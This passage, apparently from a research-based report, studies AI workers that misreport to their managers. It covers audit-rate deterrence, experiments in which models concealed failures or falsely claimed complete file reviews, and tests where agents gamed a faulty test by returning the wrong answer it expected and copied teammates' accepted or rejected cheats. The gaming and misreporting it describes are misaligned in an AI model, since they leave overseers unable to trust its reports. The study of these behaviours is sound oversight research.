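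A misaligned worker with a long-term aim might have something to lose, because its developers could retrain or replace it if they caught it, but it might also gain more from misleading the manager. If the gain were as large as the penalty, the manager would have to audit at least half of the reports to deter it.

Audits that don't deter workers still correct errors, but they catch only a fraction of false reports, equal to the audit rate times the detection rate. A 10% audit with perfect detection would deter a worker that weighs a gain of 1 from misreporting against a penalty of 9 if caught. If the worker misreports out of habit, the same audit leaves 90% of its false reports uncorrected. Apparently no published experiment has varied the audit rate to see whether AI workers report more honestly.

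### Instructions and training

Asking workers to be honest takes almost no effort. Guo and colleagues tested this on three models that had often concealed failures, adding instructions not to guess or simulate results and to report any problem promptly.

| Model | Concealed the problem, original instructions | With honesty instructions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus | 63.8% | 25.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 83.3% | 50.0% |
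| GLM-4.5 | 77.5% | 30.0% |

Guo and colleagues call the effect limited because much concealment remained, but the instructions reduced it by 40% to 61%. A manager has good reason to include such an instruction in every brief, although it still can't assume that a report of success is true.

Developers can also train models to admit failure. After an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting that they had not succeeded. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models released after that change. The models falsely claimed to have covered everything in 48.4% of their incomplete file reviews. Counting omissions as well, 93.6% of the incomplete reviews were misleading.

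These figures show that the training wasn't enough for this kind of task. We can't tell whether it helped, because there is no version of GPT-5.6 without it to compare. Training on impossible tasks may teach a model to report obstacles without teaching it to keep track of unfinished work.

Smyth and colleagues doubt that a narrow correction late in training will solve the problem, since models are under pressure to appear finished throughout training. They recommend that developers judge whether a training method has made models more honest by comparing final reports with trustworthy records of the work. Otherwise, a method that only helps a model finish more of its tasks could appear to make it more honest. How developers assign scores may matter too. A grader that reads a whole transcript but gives it a single score at the end rewards a false statement along with the good work around it.

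### Rejected work that still spreads

Rejecting a bad result may not be enough if other workers can see it. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. An agent could still pass by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected, and a manager that saw only the test results would mistake this for success.

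In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled as accepted or rejected. When the record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when it contained a teammate's accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6-luna.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But of the 172 workers who later saw the cheat in the record, 59 (34%) still cheated. The rejected code may have given them a working example of how to pass. Copying also fell only from 96% to 68% when the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent responsible.

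Warnings from honest agents worked better, but only if they came early enough. When the cheat had no label, a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. In another experiment, one warning cut it from 61 of 80 to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A note in the shared record, rather than the team chat, made almost no difference.

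Starting fresh workers seems to limit the spread of cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 39% for new agents that took over with only the first agent's notes and 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. Managers in products such as Claude Code already start most workers with a fresh context, but those workers can still find one another's code in shared files.

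The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. Each of the other models tested, including two small open ones, cheated more often after seeing an accepted cheat.

Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure honest agents' warnings reach the team before the work is accepted. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might stop workers from copying them, but Vaid has not yet tested this.
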